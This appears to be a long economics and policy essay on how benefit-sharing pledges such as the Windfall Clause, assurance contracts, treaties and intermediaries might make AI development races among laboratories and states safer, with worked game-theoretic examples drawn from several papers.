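Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, illustrates this free-rider problem with a town that will flood unless its residents build a dike six feet high. A resident gains 900 if everyone helps, and 950 if he stays at home while the others build the dike. He gets 0 if nobody helps, and loses 100 if he works alone, because the dike ends up too low. Staying at home is better for each resident whatever the others do, so the town floods.

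The residents worry that their work will be wasted and that others will profit from it. The mayor can remove the first worry by promising to start only if enough people turn up, but each resident would still rather stay at home while others build the dike. If the mayor starts only when everyone has agreed to help, nobody can stay at home and still get a dike. The choice is then between 900 and 0. This is an assurance contract, a pledge that binds only if enough others make it too.

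*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) applies the idea to AI developers. Under its version of the clause, a company that signs owes money only if it earns a windfall and all its competitors have signed too. Each developer then only has to decide whether it would rather everyone signed or nobody did.

Unfortunately, nobody signing is also a stable outcome. If one developer expects another to refuse, its own signature will achieve nothing, and any small drawback to signing is reason enough not to. The other then has no reason to sign either. Because a single refusal releases everybody, it also matters who counts as a competitor. If the list includes every frontier developer, a start-up founded next year or a Chinese state laboratory could cancel the arrangement by not signing. If the contract needs only some of them, say four out of five, each will want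 to be the one that doesn't sign.

Tabarrok's solution is for a sponsor to pay the signers if the contract fails. Suppose a foundation offers a pledge to five developers. The pledge binds if all five sign, and if any refuses, the foundation pays each signer $10 million. A developer that likes the joint pledge should now sign regardless of what it expects the others to do, since it gets either the pledge or the money. All five sign, and the foundation pays nothing.

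This works only if all five prefer the joint pledge to no pledge. If one doesn't, it will refuse, and the foundation will owe the other four $40 million. A sponsor often can't tell in advance whether all five prefer the pledge. Tabarrok also analysed the case in which each person's valuation is private. In an example with valuations spread evenly over a range, the contract succeeded only about half the time.

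Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, had earlier proved a more optimistic result for a simple collection with refunds. People contribute whatever they like towards a streetlight, and the organiser builds it if the money covers the cost and otherwise returns everything. If three neighbours each value a $100 light at $60, the light gets built, but the result doesn't determine who pays. For example, two neighbours might pay $50 each while the third pays nothing.

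Bagnoli and Lipman assume that everyone knows what the streetlight is worth to everyone else, which is unlikely to be true of competing laboratories. The light is also all or nothing, so each neighbour who pays knows that paying less would leave the street dark. A sharing fund with $9 billion, however, does nearly as much good as one with $10 billion, so each contributor can trim its share without much consequence. Bagnoli and Lipman also consider goods that come in several sizes, but they need repeated rounds of contributions to get an efficient result. An organiser could set a minimum total for an AI fund, but contributors would have to believe that the organiser would return billions of dollars if the total fell slightly short.

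Conditional pledges must also be binding once the condition is met. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* models two countries that promise to match each other's emission cuts, and finds that such promises are "cheap talk" if both countries are free to go back on them. Companies can make their pledges binding through an ordinary contract under one country's law, though rivals that agree to share profits may violate competition law.

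### Divide and conquer

An assurance contract makes each party's promise depend on everyone else's. Separate deals lack that link, which a strong developer or state can exploit. *Contracting with Externalities* (Segal 1999) studies one party that makes separate public offers to many others. To get a partner to sign, that party has to offer at least as much as the partner would have after refusing. That amount depends on how the other deals affect someone who refuses.

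If the deals others sign don't affect someone who refuses, the party making the offers earns most by making the total gain as large as possible, and separate deals are efficient. The insurance contracts are like this, because a refuser's gamble is worth 6 units whatever the others sign. There will generally be too few deals if they help those who refuse, and too many if they hurt those who refuse, since each extra deal then makes refusing less attractive for everyone else.

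Segal's examples include a monopolist that pays its customers not to buy from a possible competitor. In an AI version, a dominant developer might supply three countries and earn 8 units from each. A cheaper rival would save each country 10 units, but would enter the market only if at least two of the three were free to buy from it.

1. The developer offers the first country slightly more than 10 units to sign an exclusive contract. The country can't do better by refusing, so it signs.
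2. It makes the same offer to the second country, which signs for the same reason.
3. Only one country is now free, so the rival stays away. The third country gets no payment and still has to buy from the developer.

The developer earns 24 units and pays the three countries about 20 in total, while they give up savings of 30. Together they would have refused, since the developer's whole profit couldn't cover their loss. The developer can pay even less if each country expects the others to sign, because each will then accept almost nothing for giving up a choice it believes it has already lost.

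Chan, in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, finds that for a large class of such situations the best scheme is to rank the partners and secure their acceptance one after another. In the example, the developer would lose money by offering everyone equal terms, because three payments of 10 cost more than the 24 it earns. This favours common funds, which usually have one rule for all, but equal terms don't help in every case. Segal (2003) finds in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities* that the effect of banning different terms depends on whether partners become more or less eager to sign when others do.

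Publishing the terms of every deal helps less than one might expect. *Private contracting with externalities* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2017) shows that divide-and-conquer offers can succeed when every partner sees all of them, but not when each sees only its own and assumes that the others got the offers it had expected. Secret deals have a different problem, which Segal's earlier paper analyses. A supplier that has sold one partner a privileged position has a reason to sell the same position quietly to the next. For example, the UAE's chips are worth less to it if Saudi Arabia gets as many a year later.

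In principle, the party making the offers could link all its deals, so that each partner's answer affected everyone's terms. Segal shows that this can be efficient, but that it breaks down in large groups if acceptances sometimes fail by accident. For example, if a rule requires every party to sign, and each has a 2% chance of accidentally failing to do so, perhaps because its government falls before ratification, five parties will all sign about 90% of the time, but a hundred will do so only about 13% of the time. Such a rule could suit the handful of leading developers, but it would be a poor way to bring in a hundred beneficiary states.

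Watson (2021), in *Contractual Chains*, proves that a network of separate two-party contracts can also come close to the best joint outcome under suitable rules for making them. But his model relies on an outside party to enforce the payments, and countries usually have no such enforcer.

### Broad treaties and deep ones

States can try to solve the holdout problem with a treaty, but each is free not to sign. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) asked how many states would sign if members always kept their word and together chose whatever was best for them as a group.

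In the earlier example with 20 states, each state that follows the safety rule loses 10 units and provides 1 unit to every state, including itself. A treaty with 11 members gives each of them 11 − 10 = 1 unit. If one left, the other 10 would gain nothing by continuing, so the treaty would end and the leaver would lose its 1 unit. Each member therefore stays. With 12 members, a state that leaves knows the other 11 will continue. It would gain 11 units outside the treaty instead of 2 inside, so it leaves. The treaty ends up with 11 members that gain 1 unit each, while the 9 states outside gain 11 each.

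All 20 states would stay in the treaty only if the departure of any one would end it. Suppose, for example, that following the rule cost 19.5 units. If one state left, the other 19 would lose by continuing, so the treaty would end. But with all 20 in, each state would gain only half a unit. Barrett's main result is that a treaty covering the whole world can sustain full cooperation only when there is little to gain from it. Assuming perfect compliance doesn't change this, because the limit comes from states that never join.

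What counts as a small number of states depends on the problem. Barrett finds that three can be too many in some cases and 200 few enough in others. This is mildly encouraging for a pact among developers, who are few, but discouraging for a global fund that relies on many states to contribute.

A weaker promise may attract more members. In a later paper, Barrett finds that countries often do better with a "broad but shallow" treaty that everyone joins than with a "narrow but deep" one. In the example, the 11-member treaty produces a total gain of 110 units, including gains to the states outside it. If all 20 states followed a weaker rule with 60% of the costs and benefits, the total would be 120. The same trade-off applies to a sharing pledge, since a 2% share of windfall profits from every developer could raise more than a 20% share from the one developer that cares most.

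*A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) finds that a coalition whose members cooperate only partly can become large over time, but that broad, shallow agreements tend to be short-lived. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* reports that Barrett's result for large numbers of countries still holds with two agreements, so splitting one treaty in two doesn't solve the problem either.

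### Making it costly to stay out

Barrett's model assumes that nobody can exclude outsiders from a treaty's benefits. Nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, partly because it restricted trade with non-members. Barrett contrasts the protocol with the Kyoto climate treaty, which had no such deterrent.

The economist William Nordhaus based a climate policy proposal on this. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) first models ten identical countries without penalties. They form five coalitions of two, and their average carbon price is only a fifth of the efficient level. Nordhaus then adds a uniform tariff on all members' imports from non-members. In his simulations, a fairly low tariff attracts a large membership as long as the carbon price required of members is no more than about $50 a ton.

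A club can also start with a few large members. *Tiered Climate Clubs* (Iverson 2024) models one in which the United States and the European Union set a high carbon price, and other countries face tariffs unless they set their own at a fixed fraction of that level. In the model, emission cuts are four and a half times as large as when countries act separately.

A similar measure could put pressure on AI developers that refuse to share. Suppose a group of countries puts a 5% levy on AI sales by any developer that hasn't signed the Windfall Clause. A developer with $40 billion of sales in those countries would pay $2 billion a year for staying out, though it could pass some of that on to its customers. Signing would cost it nothing until its profits passed 0.1% of world output, so even a small penalty would make signing worthwhile.

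After a windfall, however, signing could cost the laboratory more than holding out. If it earned a profit of $2 trillion on sales of $3 trillion, half of them in member countries, the clause would take $209 billion a year and the levy only $75 billion. The levy would have to be about 14% to make signing cheaper. The countries would also have to be willing to tax a system that their hospitals and offices might by then depend on.

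A club could instead withhold the shared gains from non-members, as a leading state would under strategic benefit sharing. But that would punish people whose government stayed out, and they may be among those who most need the help.

### Signing now or waiting

The insurance argument favours signing as early as possible. Bova and colleagues reach a less clear-cut result because the developers in their model aren't risk-averse and gain from the clause mainly through a safer race. These developers are often more willing to sign once they know who is ahead. Those that signed early rarely want to leave, although a leader would like to renegotiate a smaller pledge. The exception is a leader so far in front that it can already be careful, because the clause would only cost it money. In both models, a runaway leader is therefore the hardest party to sign up. Bova and colleagues also advise against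 waiting, since persuading every competitor could take a long time.

The main argument for waiting is that people may sign away things they don't yet understand. Forethought cites Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums. A small group of insiders ended up with enormous fortunes. Without limits on selling, personal accounts of AI shares would carry the same risk.

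One compromise is to sign for a limited period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. Forethought points out that with AI, the new terms would reflect who was stronger at the time of the review, and both sides might race for a better position as the date approached. A short deal can therefore lose much of the insurance that made it worth signing. Another option is a long deal with an escape clause that lets an agreed arbiter cancel terms that were clearly unwise when signed.

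In an online discussion of Forethought's proposal, Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested going further, with the parties agreeing only on general principles now and trusting wiser people, or AI systems, to work out the details later. Another commenter, OscarD, wanted the United States and China to build one superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) together instead of dividing resources between them. Michael Dickens replied that if the two countries were willing to cooperate, he would much rather they agreed not to build superintelligence until there was broad agreement on how to do so safely. Dickens's proposal would also leave more time for an insurance deal, since neither side could win in the meantime.

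If a deal contains only principles, the winner will have the most influence over what they mean. The parties could instead settle different parts of the deal at different times. Each party's share is easiest to settle before anyone knows who will win, and a formula like the Windfall Clause's can fix it decades ahead. Decisions about how to spend the money can wait until the money exists.

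## Whether sharing the prize makes a race safer

Developers in a race have a reason to skimp on safety, because testing takes time and coming first may bring far more than coming second. Sharing the prize narrows that gap, so it might give them less reason to hurry. So far the evidence comes from formal models. Sharing helps in most of them, but how much depends on who gets the money and whether the rivals expect to receive it.

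### A race in which safety costs speed

Bova and colleagues added the Windfall Clause to a model of an AI race that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2016. Each firm has a capability between 0 and *μ*. This capability measures how fast the firm could build transformative AI if it took no precautions. Each firm chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its system causes no disaster. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the firm with the highest score wins. A disaster leaves every firm with nothing.

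Winning without a disaster is worth 1. The value of losing depends on enmity, *e*, which measures how much a firm minds a rival's victory. At 0 the firm doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. If the winner chooses safety *s*, its expected payoff is *s* and the loser's is (1 − *e*) × *s*.

Suppose the leader's capability is 0.2 higher than the follower's, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose full safety, the follower could win by choosing a safety level just under 0.8, which would be worth almost 0.8 to it, against 0.5 for losing. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety to 0.4, where the follower no longer gains by overtaking. The follower would have to drop to 0.2 to win, and a 20% chance of the full prize is worth the same as a 40% chance of half of it. The chance of disaster is then 60%. In general, the winner's safety is the capability gap divided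 by enmity, or 1 if the gap is at least as large as enmity.

Now suppose the winner has pledged a share *τ* of the prize to good causes. Donation enmity, *d*, measures how bad the firms think those causes are, on the same scale as before. The pledge has the same effect on safety as lowering enmity to

*e* × (1 − *τ*) / (1 − *τd*)

If the pledge is half the prize and donation enmity is 0.2, winning is worth 0.9*s*, because the winner keeps half the prize and values the donated half at 0.8 of its own money. Losing is worth 0.65*s*. The follower has less to gain by overtaking, so the leader can raise its safety level to 0.72, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 28%.

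That is one race with a known gap. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman averaged over all the possible gaps by assuming that each firm's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *μ*. With *n* firms, and *μ* at least as large as *e*, the risk of disaster is

1 − *μ* / (*e*(*n* + 1)) + (*μ* − *e*)^(*n*+1) / (*e*(*n* + 1)*μ*^*n*)

With two firms, a maximum capability of 2, and an enmity of 0.5, this comes to 1 − 1.333 + 0.5625, or 22.9%. The table shows the effect of the winner pledging half the prize.

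| Pledge | Donation enmity | Risk of disaster | Expected payoff of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22.9% | 0.58 |
| Half the prize | 0 (as good as keeping the money) | 12.0% | 0.77 |
| Half the prize | 0.2 | 13.2% | 0.67 |
| Half the prize | 0.5 (as bad as a rival's victory) | 15.7% | 0.53 |
| Half the prize | 1 (as bad as a disaster) | 22.9% | 0.29 |

The pledge in the last row does not make the race safer. It halves the value of both winning and losing, so the follower is as tempted to overtake as before. A fund makes this race safer only if the losers value what it does. A Chinese laboratory might value a fund that spent an American rival's winnings on vaccines for everyone, but probably not one that the American government controlled. In the row with donation enmity of 0.5, the race would be safer, but the firms would be worse off than with no pledge and so would not sign.

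Larger pledges work better in this model. If the winner pledges everything to causes with a donation enmity of 0.2, no firm gains by winning, so no firm cuts safety. The risk of disaster falls to zero and each firm's payoff rises to 0.8. A leader that already knew its lead was 0.2 would prefer to pledge about 65%, the smallest share that makes full safety possible, because it would keep more of the prize. Its payoff would then be 0.87.

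Small pledges reduce the risk only slightly. With the same donation enmity, a pledge of a tenth lowers it from 22.9% to 21.2%. The Windfall Clause's illustrative rates would take about a tenth of a profit equal to 2% of world output, so on these numbers the clause would barely slow anyone down. A pledge of profits may also leave out part of what the rivals want. Bova and colleagues note that the prize could be market share or economic power, and a company that gave away half its profits would still control the technology.

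### When a shared disaster drops out of the decision

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, examines a later moment, when two rivals such as the United States and China each have to decide whether to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI) before the other does. The model uses five quantities:

- *V* is the value of a safe AGI.
- *π* is the chance that the system is safe, which rises with the time spent on safety research.
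- *D* is the cost of a disaster to each side.
- *I* is the cost of deploying.
- *S* is the share of *V* that goes to the runner-up.

The side that deploys first expects (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*. The runner-up expects *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*. The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both, because a disaster would hit both sides whoever caused it. It therefore cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better as soon as *V* passes what Tan calls the preemption threshold:

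*I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*)

A player that considered only whether deployment was worth its own costs and risks would wait for the survival threshold:

(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)*π*)

Suppose the system has an 80% chance of being safe, a disaster would cost each side 100, deploying costs 10, and the runner-up gets nothing. The preemption threshold is then 12.5 and the survival threshold is 37.5. If AGI is worth 30, the side that deploys first expects to lose 6 (24 − 20 − 10). The side that follows expects to lose 20, so each side would rather deploy first than follow. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region".

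A worse disaster does not deter anyone in this model. If each side would lose 200 instead of 100, the preemption threshold stays at 12.5 while the survival threshold rises to 62.5, so the region between them widens. For the same reason, Tan doubts that a limited accident would slow the race by itself, even if it convinced everyone that the danger was real.

Giving the runner-up a share raises the preemption threshold, because following becomes more attractive. Write *x* for the expected loss from a disaster divided by the cost of deploying. The share that closes the region is

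*x* / (1 + 2*x*)

In the example the expected loss is 20 and deployment costs 10, so *x* is 2 and the runner-up has to get 40%. Both thresholds are then 62.5. Deployment also starts to benefit the two sides combined at 62.5, because the loss from a disaster is counted once for each side. The required share is 33% if *x* is 1 and 48% if *x* is 10, and it never reaches half.

A share of 10% would raise the preemption threshold only from 12.5 to 15.6. It would also raise the survival threshold, from 37.5 to 41.7, because the leader would keep less of the prize. Deployment would come a little later, but the suicide region would be slightly wider. As in the model of Bova and colleagues, a small amount of sharing achieves almost nothing.

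Tan considers liability as another way to close the region. Each side would post a deposit before deploying and forfeit it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. To close the region, the deposit would have to be twice one side's loss from a disaster, or 200 in the example. Tan concedes that no company or state could post that much for global ruin, though a smaller deposit still helps. A deposit of 20 would raise the preemption threshold from 12.5 to 17.5.

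Inspections could also help while neither side is close to AGI, because each can see that it has time. Near the end of the race they could make things worse, since a side that learns it is about to lose may rush out an unsafe system. Tan would therefore combine inspections with sharing, to make losing less frightening.

### Paying the rival or paying a fund

The share in Tan's formula goes to the other contender, as it would in a two-party transfer, which makes winning worth less and losing worth more. A Windfall Clause pays an outside fund instead. Assuming both sides value the fund's work equally, this only makes winning worth less, so its effect is much weaker by the same arithmetic.

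In the example, giving the rival 40% raises the preemption threshold to 62.5, but giving an outside fund 40% raises it only to 20.8. The fund would have to receive 80% to have the same effect. How much the two sides value the fund's work doesn't change this threshold, because the system is equally safe whoever deploys it and the runner-up gets the benefit of the fund either way. In the model of Bova and colleagues, by contrast, a firm can overtake only by cutting safety. That puts the fund's work at risk, so a firm that values the work has a reason to hold back.

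Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, makes it possible to compare the two designs for three laboratories. Each chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Slowing down gives safety research more time, but it also costs the laboratory some of its chance of winning. A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if that lowers the total risk by at least

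*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*w*

Gan sets *N*, the number of laboratories, at 3; *r*, the monthly rate at which they discount later gains, at 0.25%; *κ*, which measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, at 7.5%; and *w*, the winner's share of the industry's value, at one half. These values give about 8.3% a month. If one rule set the same pace for all three laboratories, they would accept a month of delay for a reduction of only 0.25%, because none would fall behind by waiting.

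If the laboratories agreed to split half the prize equally among themselves, *w* would fall to a quarter and the required reduction to 4.5% a month. In Gan's calculations, the laboratories then cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to about 8%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. If they gave half the prize to outsiders instead, *w* would be a third and the required reduction would be 5.75% a month, which leaves the risk above 53%. Either kind of sharing lowers the risk much less than a common limit on speed, which lowers it to 6%.

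Gan takes the 75% as an illustration from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan starts from 25% instead, the contest for the prize explains on average about 44% of the difference between racing and a common rule, rather than 65%. Sharing money would then solve less of the problem. The rest arises because each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger it creates.

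Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety controls and audits that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, and Gan expects the race to continue just as fast because each laboratory still gains as much from speeding up.

Sharing knowledge could do more than sharing money to make a race safer. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would all slow to the pace a common rule would set. Real publication would fall well short of this, because laboratories could keep their best work private or publish late. Foreign rivals would also read the findings.

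### Deals through an intermediary

Laboratories could also share resources while the race is still on. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, builds on Tan's model to compare deals that laboratories make directly with deals through an intermediary. The intermediary matches laboratories that could pool computing power or data, charges a fee, and spends the fee on safety research. (A Pigouvian tax charges people for the harm they cause to others.)

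Let *G* be the total gain from a deal, *h* the cost of arranging it directly, and *f* the intermediary's fee. The two laboratories split both the gain and the costs. Arranging a deal directly is expensive because they have to find data and designs that fit together, agree on who owns the results, and check on each other without a referee. The scheme has four conditions:

1. The fee is lower than the cost of a direct deal: *f* < *h*.
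2. The deal is worth making: *f* < *G*.
3. The fee covers the harm. Pooling resources brings deployment closer, so *f* should equal the resulting drop in the chance of safety multiplied by *D*.
4. Going around the intermediary doesn't pay: *f*/2 < *m* × (*G*/2 − *f*/2) × *γ*/(1 − *γ*), where *m* is the number of deals a year and *γ* is the discount factor.

Suppose two laboratories equally split the value and costs of a $10 billion deal. Arranging it directly would cost $12 billion, while an intermediary would charge $4 billion. Each laboratory would gain $3 billion through the intermediary and lose $1 billion on a direct deal. Once the laboratories know each other, they could cut out the intermediary next time and save $2 billion each. If the intermediary then refused to deal with them again, each would lose $3 billion a year, assuming one deal a year. Staying with the intermediary is therefore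 more profitable if the annual discount factor is above 0.4. With one deal every ten years, the discount factor would have to be above about 0.91.

The second and third conditions are harder to meet together. If the deal lowers the chance of safety by half a percentage point and a disaster would cost $800 billion, the fee should be $4 billion. If a disaster would cost $8 trillion, the fee should be $40 billion, four times what the deal is worth. The laboratories would refuse, which is the right result because the deal would do more harm than good. But the intermediary would collect nothing for safety research, and the race would go on as before. Kapelko expects the gain from cooperation to be far larger than any reasonable fee, but this is least likely to be true for the worst disasters.

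If the fees do come in, they speed up safety research and so raise *π*, which lowers the survival threshold towards the preemption threshold. But unless safety is certain, Tan's region closes only if the runner-up gets some share of the prize. With *D* at 100 and *I* at 10, a 40% share closes it once AGI is 80% likely to be safe, while a 10% share closes it only once that probability reaches 98.75%. Paying for safety research and sharing the prize therefore work best together.

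The fund could also backfire. Research meant to make AI safer may also make it more capable, and in Kapelko's model the fund has to make AI safe before the leading laboratory has a system valuable enough to deploy. Let *ρ* be the proportion of the fund's spending that ends up speeding up capabilities. The fund can win only if *ρ* is below

*a* / (*a* + *b*)

The term *a* is larger when a dollar buys more safety and when the leader is further from deploying. The term *b* is larger when more safety work remains and when each misdirected dollar speeds up capabilities more. If the two are equal, the fund fails once half its spending leaks. If *b* is four times *a*, it fails once 20% leaks. The share that can leak before the fund fails therefore shrinks as the leader approaches deployment.

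Kapelko proves that above the limit, no number of extra deals can make the scheme work. In a stricter version of the calculation, a large enough fund does harm if there is any leak, because the leak grows in proportion to the fund while the time saved on safety grows more slowly.

Kapelko's remedy is to pay only for projects whose results correlate little with a model's general ability. This would be difficult to apply because researchers still disagree about, for example, how far interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, favours safety over capability. The scheme would also leave out the rivalry that worries Tan most. Kapelko considers a match between the American and Chinese government programmes highly unlikely because of export controls and similar rules on both sides.

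### Models in which the danger restrains the racers

Some researchers dispute the claim that a shared disaster does not deter racing. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a normal and an accelerated programme. The country that gets AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, the added risk reduces both countries' payoffs by *c*. A country that holds back while the other accelerates has a probability *q*, below one half, of getting AGI first.

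If both countries hold back, each has an even chance of coming first. A country that broke ranks would raise its chance from 0.5 to 1 − *q*, and both would pay *c*. Mutual restraint is therefore stable if

(0.5 − *q*) × (*A* − *B*) < *c*

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *q* is 0.3. A country that accelerates while the other holds back gains 0.2 × 80 = 16, before counting the added risk. If that risk lowers its payoff by 10, both countries accelerate, though both would be better off holding back. If it lowers its payoff by 20, restraint is stable without any sharing.

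Sharing the prize makes restraint stable at a lower level of danger. With a cost of 10, the winner would have to give the loser a little over 15, narrowing the gap between them from 80 to less than 50. An outside fund would have to receive over 30 to narrow the gap as much, because here too a payment to the rival both lowers the winner's payoff and raises the loser's.

Tan reaches the opposite conclusion from Abraham and colleagues because they make different assumptions about the rival. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and treats the rival's acceleration as given. The added risk is then there whatever you do, so it doesn't affect your choice, and you accelerate too. If the rival is holding back, you would create the risk yourself by accelerating, and a large enough risk will stop you. In Tan's example, where AGI is worth 30, a country whose rival is prepared to wait gets 0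 if it also waits and loses 6 if it deploys.

In the model of Abraham and colleagues, it is also stable for both countries to accelerate, however large the risk, as long as coming first is worth more than coming second. A sharing deal can therefore make restraint possible, but each country still has to believe that the other is holding back. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls this a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would cheat even if it trusted the other.

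In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Disaster becomes possible when the most advanced system gets ahead of safety research, so a firm in the lead can limit the danger by pausing. In equilibrium, the firms race when risk is low and may either race or keep pace with safety research when it is intermediate. When risk is high, restraint is the only equilibrium.

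Suppose both firms' profits would grow 10% a year if they raced, and safety research advances half as fast as AI could. If the firms slowed AI to the pace of safety research, their profits would still grow 5% a year. Two equally advanced firms would then both earn more by slowing down if racing carried a disaster risk of more than about 5% a year. In this model, greater danger gives firms more reason to slow down, the reverse of Tan's result.

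Secrecy weakens this restraint. If a firm can hide a new system until deployment, it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, which makes cheating more tempting. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that firms facing a high risk would stop if their rivals stopped, but that when they can't see clearly whether the others have stopped, each holds out, hoping its rivals will give in. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) suggests risks that build up over time could also create conditions for cooperation between the United States and China.

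These results suggest that inspection may matter as much to a sharing agreement as the size of the share. In the example from Abraham and colleagues, a 15% transfer is enough only if each country can tell that the other is holding back. If neither can, Tan's much larger shares are the better guide.

### Unequal rivals, more rivals and broken promises

Tan's basic model treats the two sides as equals, but the results change if each thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose each believes its own system would be 80% safe and its rival's only 75%. Each then sees deploying first as a way to protect the world as well as win the prize. With a disaster cost of 100, this belief halves the preemption threshold, from 12.5 to 6.25. A higher disaster cost now speeds up the race, because it makes each side more eager to keep the decision out of its rival's hands. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements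 by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman.

Sharing still helps in this case, but much less. A 40% share for the runner-up would raise the threshold to about 28, compared with 62.5 when the two sides trust each other's safety work equally. If independent testing convinced each side that the other was equally careful, sharing would regain its full effect without any more money.

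More rivals make sharing more expensive. Tan notes that the disaster still cancels out with many players. If the winner pays an equal amount to each runner-up, the total share that closes the region with *n* players is

(*n* − 1)*x* / (1 + *nx*)

With *x* at 2, the winner gives away 40% of the prize when there are two players, but about 73% when there are five, or 18% to each of the four losers. The winner of a five-player race would also have a much stronger reason to break its promise than the winner of a two-player race.

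In other models too, the race becomes more dangerous as firms join. In the first example from Bova and colleagues, the risk rises from 23% with two firms to 45% with five. The five firms would also be more willing to sign, because the race would otherwise be so dangerous. They would pledge the whole prize even to causes they disliked more than a rival's victory, up to a donation enmity of 0.67. In Gan's model, four or five laboratories put nearly all their computing power into capability research, and the risk rises to 81%. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a critical number of firms above which firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

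An agreement that leaves out one serious competitor may therefore achieve little. Gan finds that if one of the three laboratories slowed to the pace set by the common rule while the others chose their own speed, the risk would fall only from 75% to 57%.

Finally, the benefits of sharing in these models come from promises that everyone expects the winner to keep. In Tan's example, a 40% share raises the preemption threshold from 12.5 to 62.5. If both sides think there is only an even chance that the winner will pay, whichever side wins, the threshold rises only to 20.8. If each side plans to break its own promise and gives its rival an even chance of paying, it rises to 15.6, about the same as with a reliable promise of 10%. A transfer to the rival has the stronger effect when the winner pays, but it requires the winner to give money to the party it has just beaten.

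## What keeps a promise to share when no court can enforce it

A winner will pay a beaten rival, or a poor country on another continent, only if refusing would harm it. Where no court can impose a penalty, the people who were counting on the money have to impose one themselves, by no longer doing something the winner values.

### When a payer keeps paying

Suppose a developer promises to pay a beneficiary *T* every year, and the beneficiary's cooperation is worth *V* a year to the developer. The cooperation might be access to a market, electricity for data centres, or a decision not to build a rival system. Each year the beneficiary cooperates first and the developer pays at the end.

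If the developer keeps the money this year, it gains *T*. The beneficiary then stops cooperating, and from next year the developer loses *V* − *T* every year. With a discount factor of *δ*, a loss of 1 in every future year is worth *δ* + *δ*² + *δ*³ + ..., or *δ*/(1 − *δ*), today. The developer therefore keeps paying if

*T* ≤ *δ*/(1 − *δ*) × (*V* − *T*)

A promise that no court can enforce holds only if *T* ≤ *δV*, where *T* is the gain from breaking it today and *δV* is the discounted value of continuing the relationship. Fahn, MacLeod and Muehlheusser (2023), in *Past and Future Developments in the Economics of Relational Contracts*, trace research on relational contracts to this comparison. If breaking a promise brings no future loss, nothing enforces it. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), firms that agree to limit automation each gain by breaking the agreement, whatever the others do.

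Suppose the developer has a discount factor of 0.9, so that losing 1 a year, starting next year, is equivalent to losing 9 today. It promises 4 a year to each of two beneficiaries. The first one's cooperation is worth 10 a year to the developer, and the second one's is worth only 4.2.

| Promise | Gain from not paying | Loss from then on | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First beneficiary alone | 4 | 9 × (10 − 4) = 54 | Yes |
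| Second beneficiary alone | 4 | 9 × (4.2 − 4) = 1.8 | No |
| Both, joined | 8 | 54 + 1.8 = 55.8 | Yes |

Joining the promises makes the second one safe, provided the first beneficiary would stop cooperating if the developer cheated the second. The developer can also be much less patient, since the joined promises require a discount factor of only about 0.56, compared with more than 0.95 for the second promise alone.

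The first beneficiary might not punish a breach that cost it nothing. If cooperating costs it 1 a year, its deal is worth 3 a year, which it would be giving up over someone else's money. It might still do so if it thought the breach meant it would be cheated next. Even then, it and the developer would both gain by quietly resuming their deal.

Fahn and colleagues describe a way round this, in which the punisher continues the relationship on terms that leave the cheat no better off than it would be without a deal. For example, the first beneficiary could demand nearly 10 a year in advance, which would hurt the developer almost as much as a boycott and make the beneficiary richer.

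A common fund makes punishment easier to arrange, because any shortfall costs the first beneficiary something too.

### Where a pool gets its extra strength

In *Multilateral Contracting and the Employment Relationship*, Levin (2002) analyzes a firm that promises its workers rewards no court would enforce. If workers treat each promise as separate, the firm needs a reason to keep each one. If all the workers would withdraw their goodwill after any breach, the firm only needs their combined goodwill to be worth at least as much as it would save by breaking all its promises. The firm's more valuable relationships can then give it a reason to keep promises to other workers that it would otherwise break.

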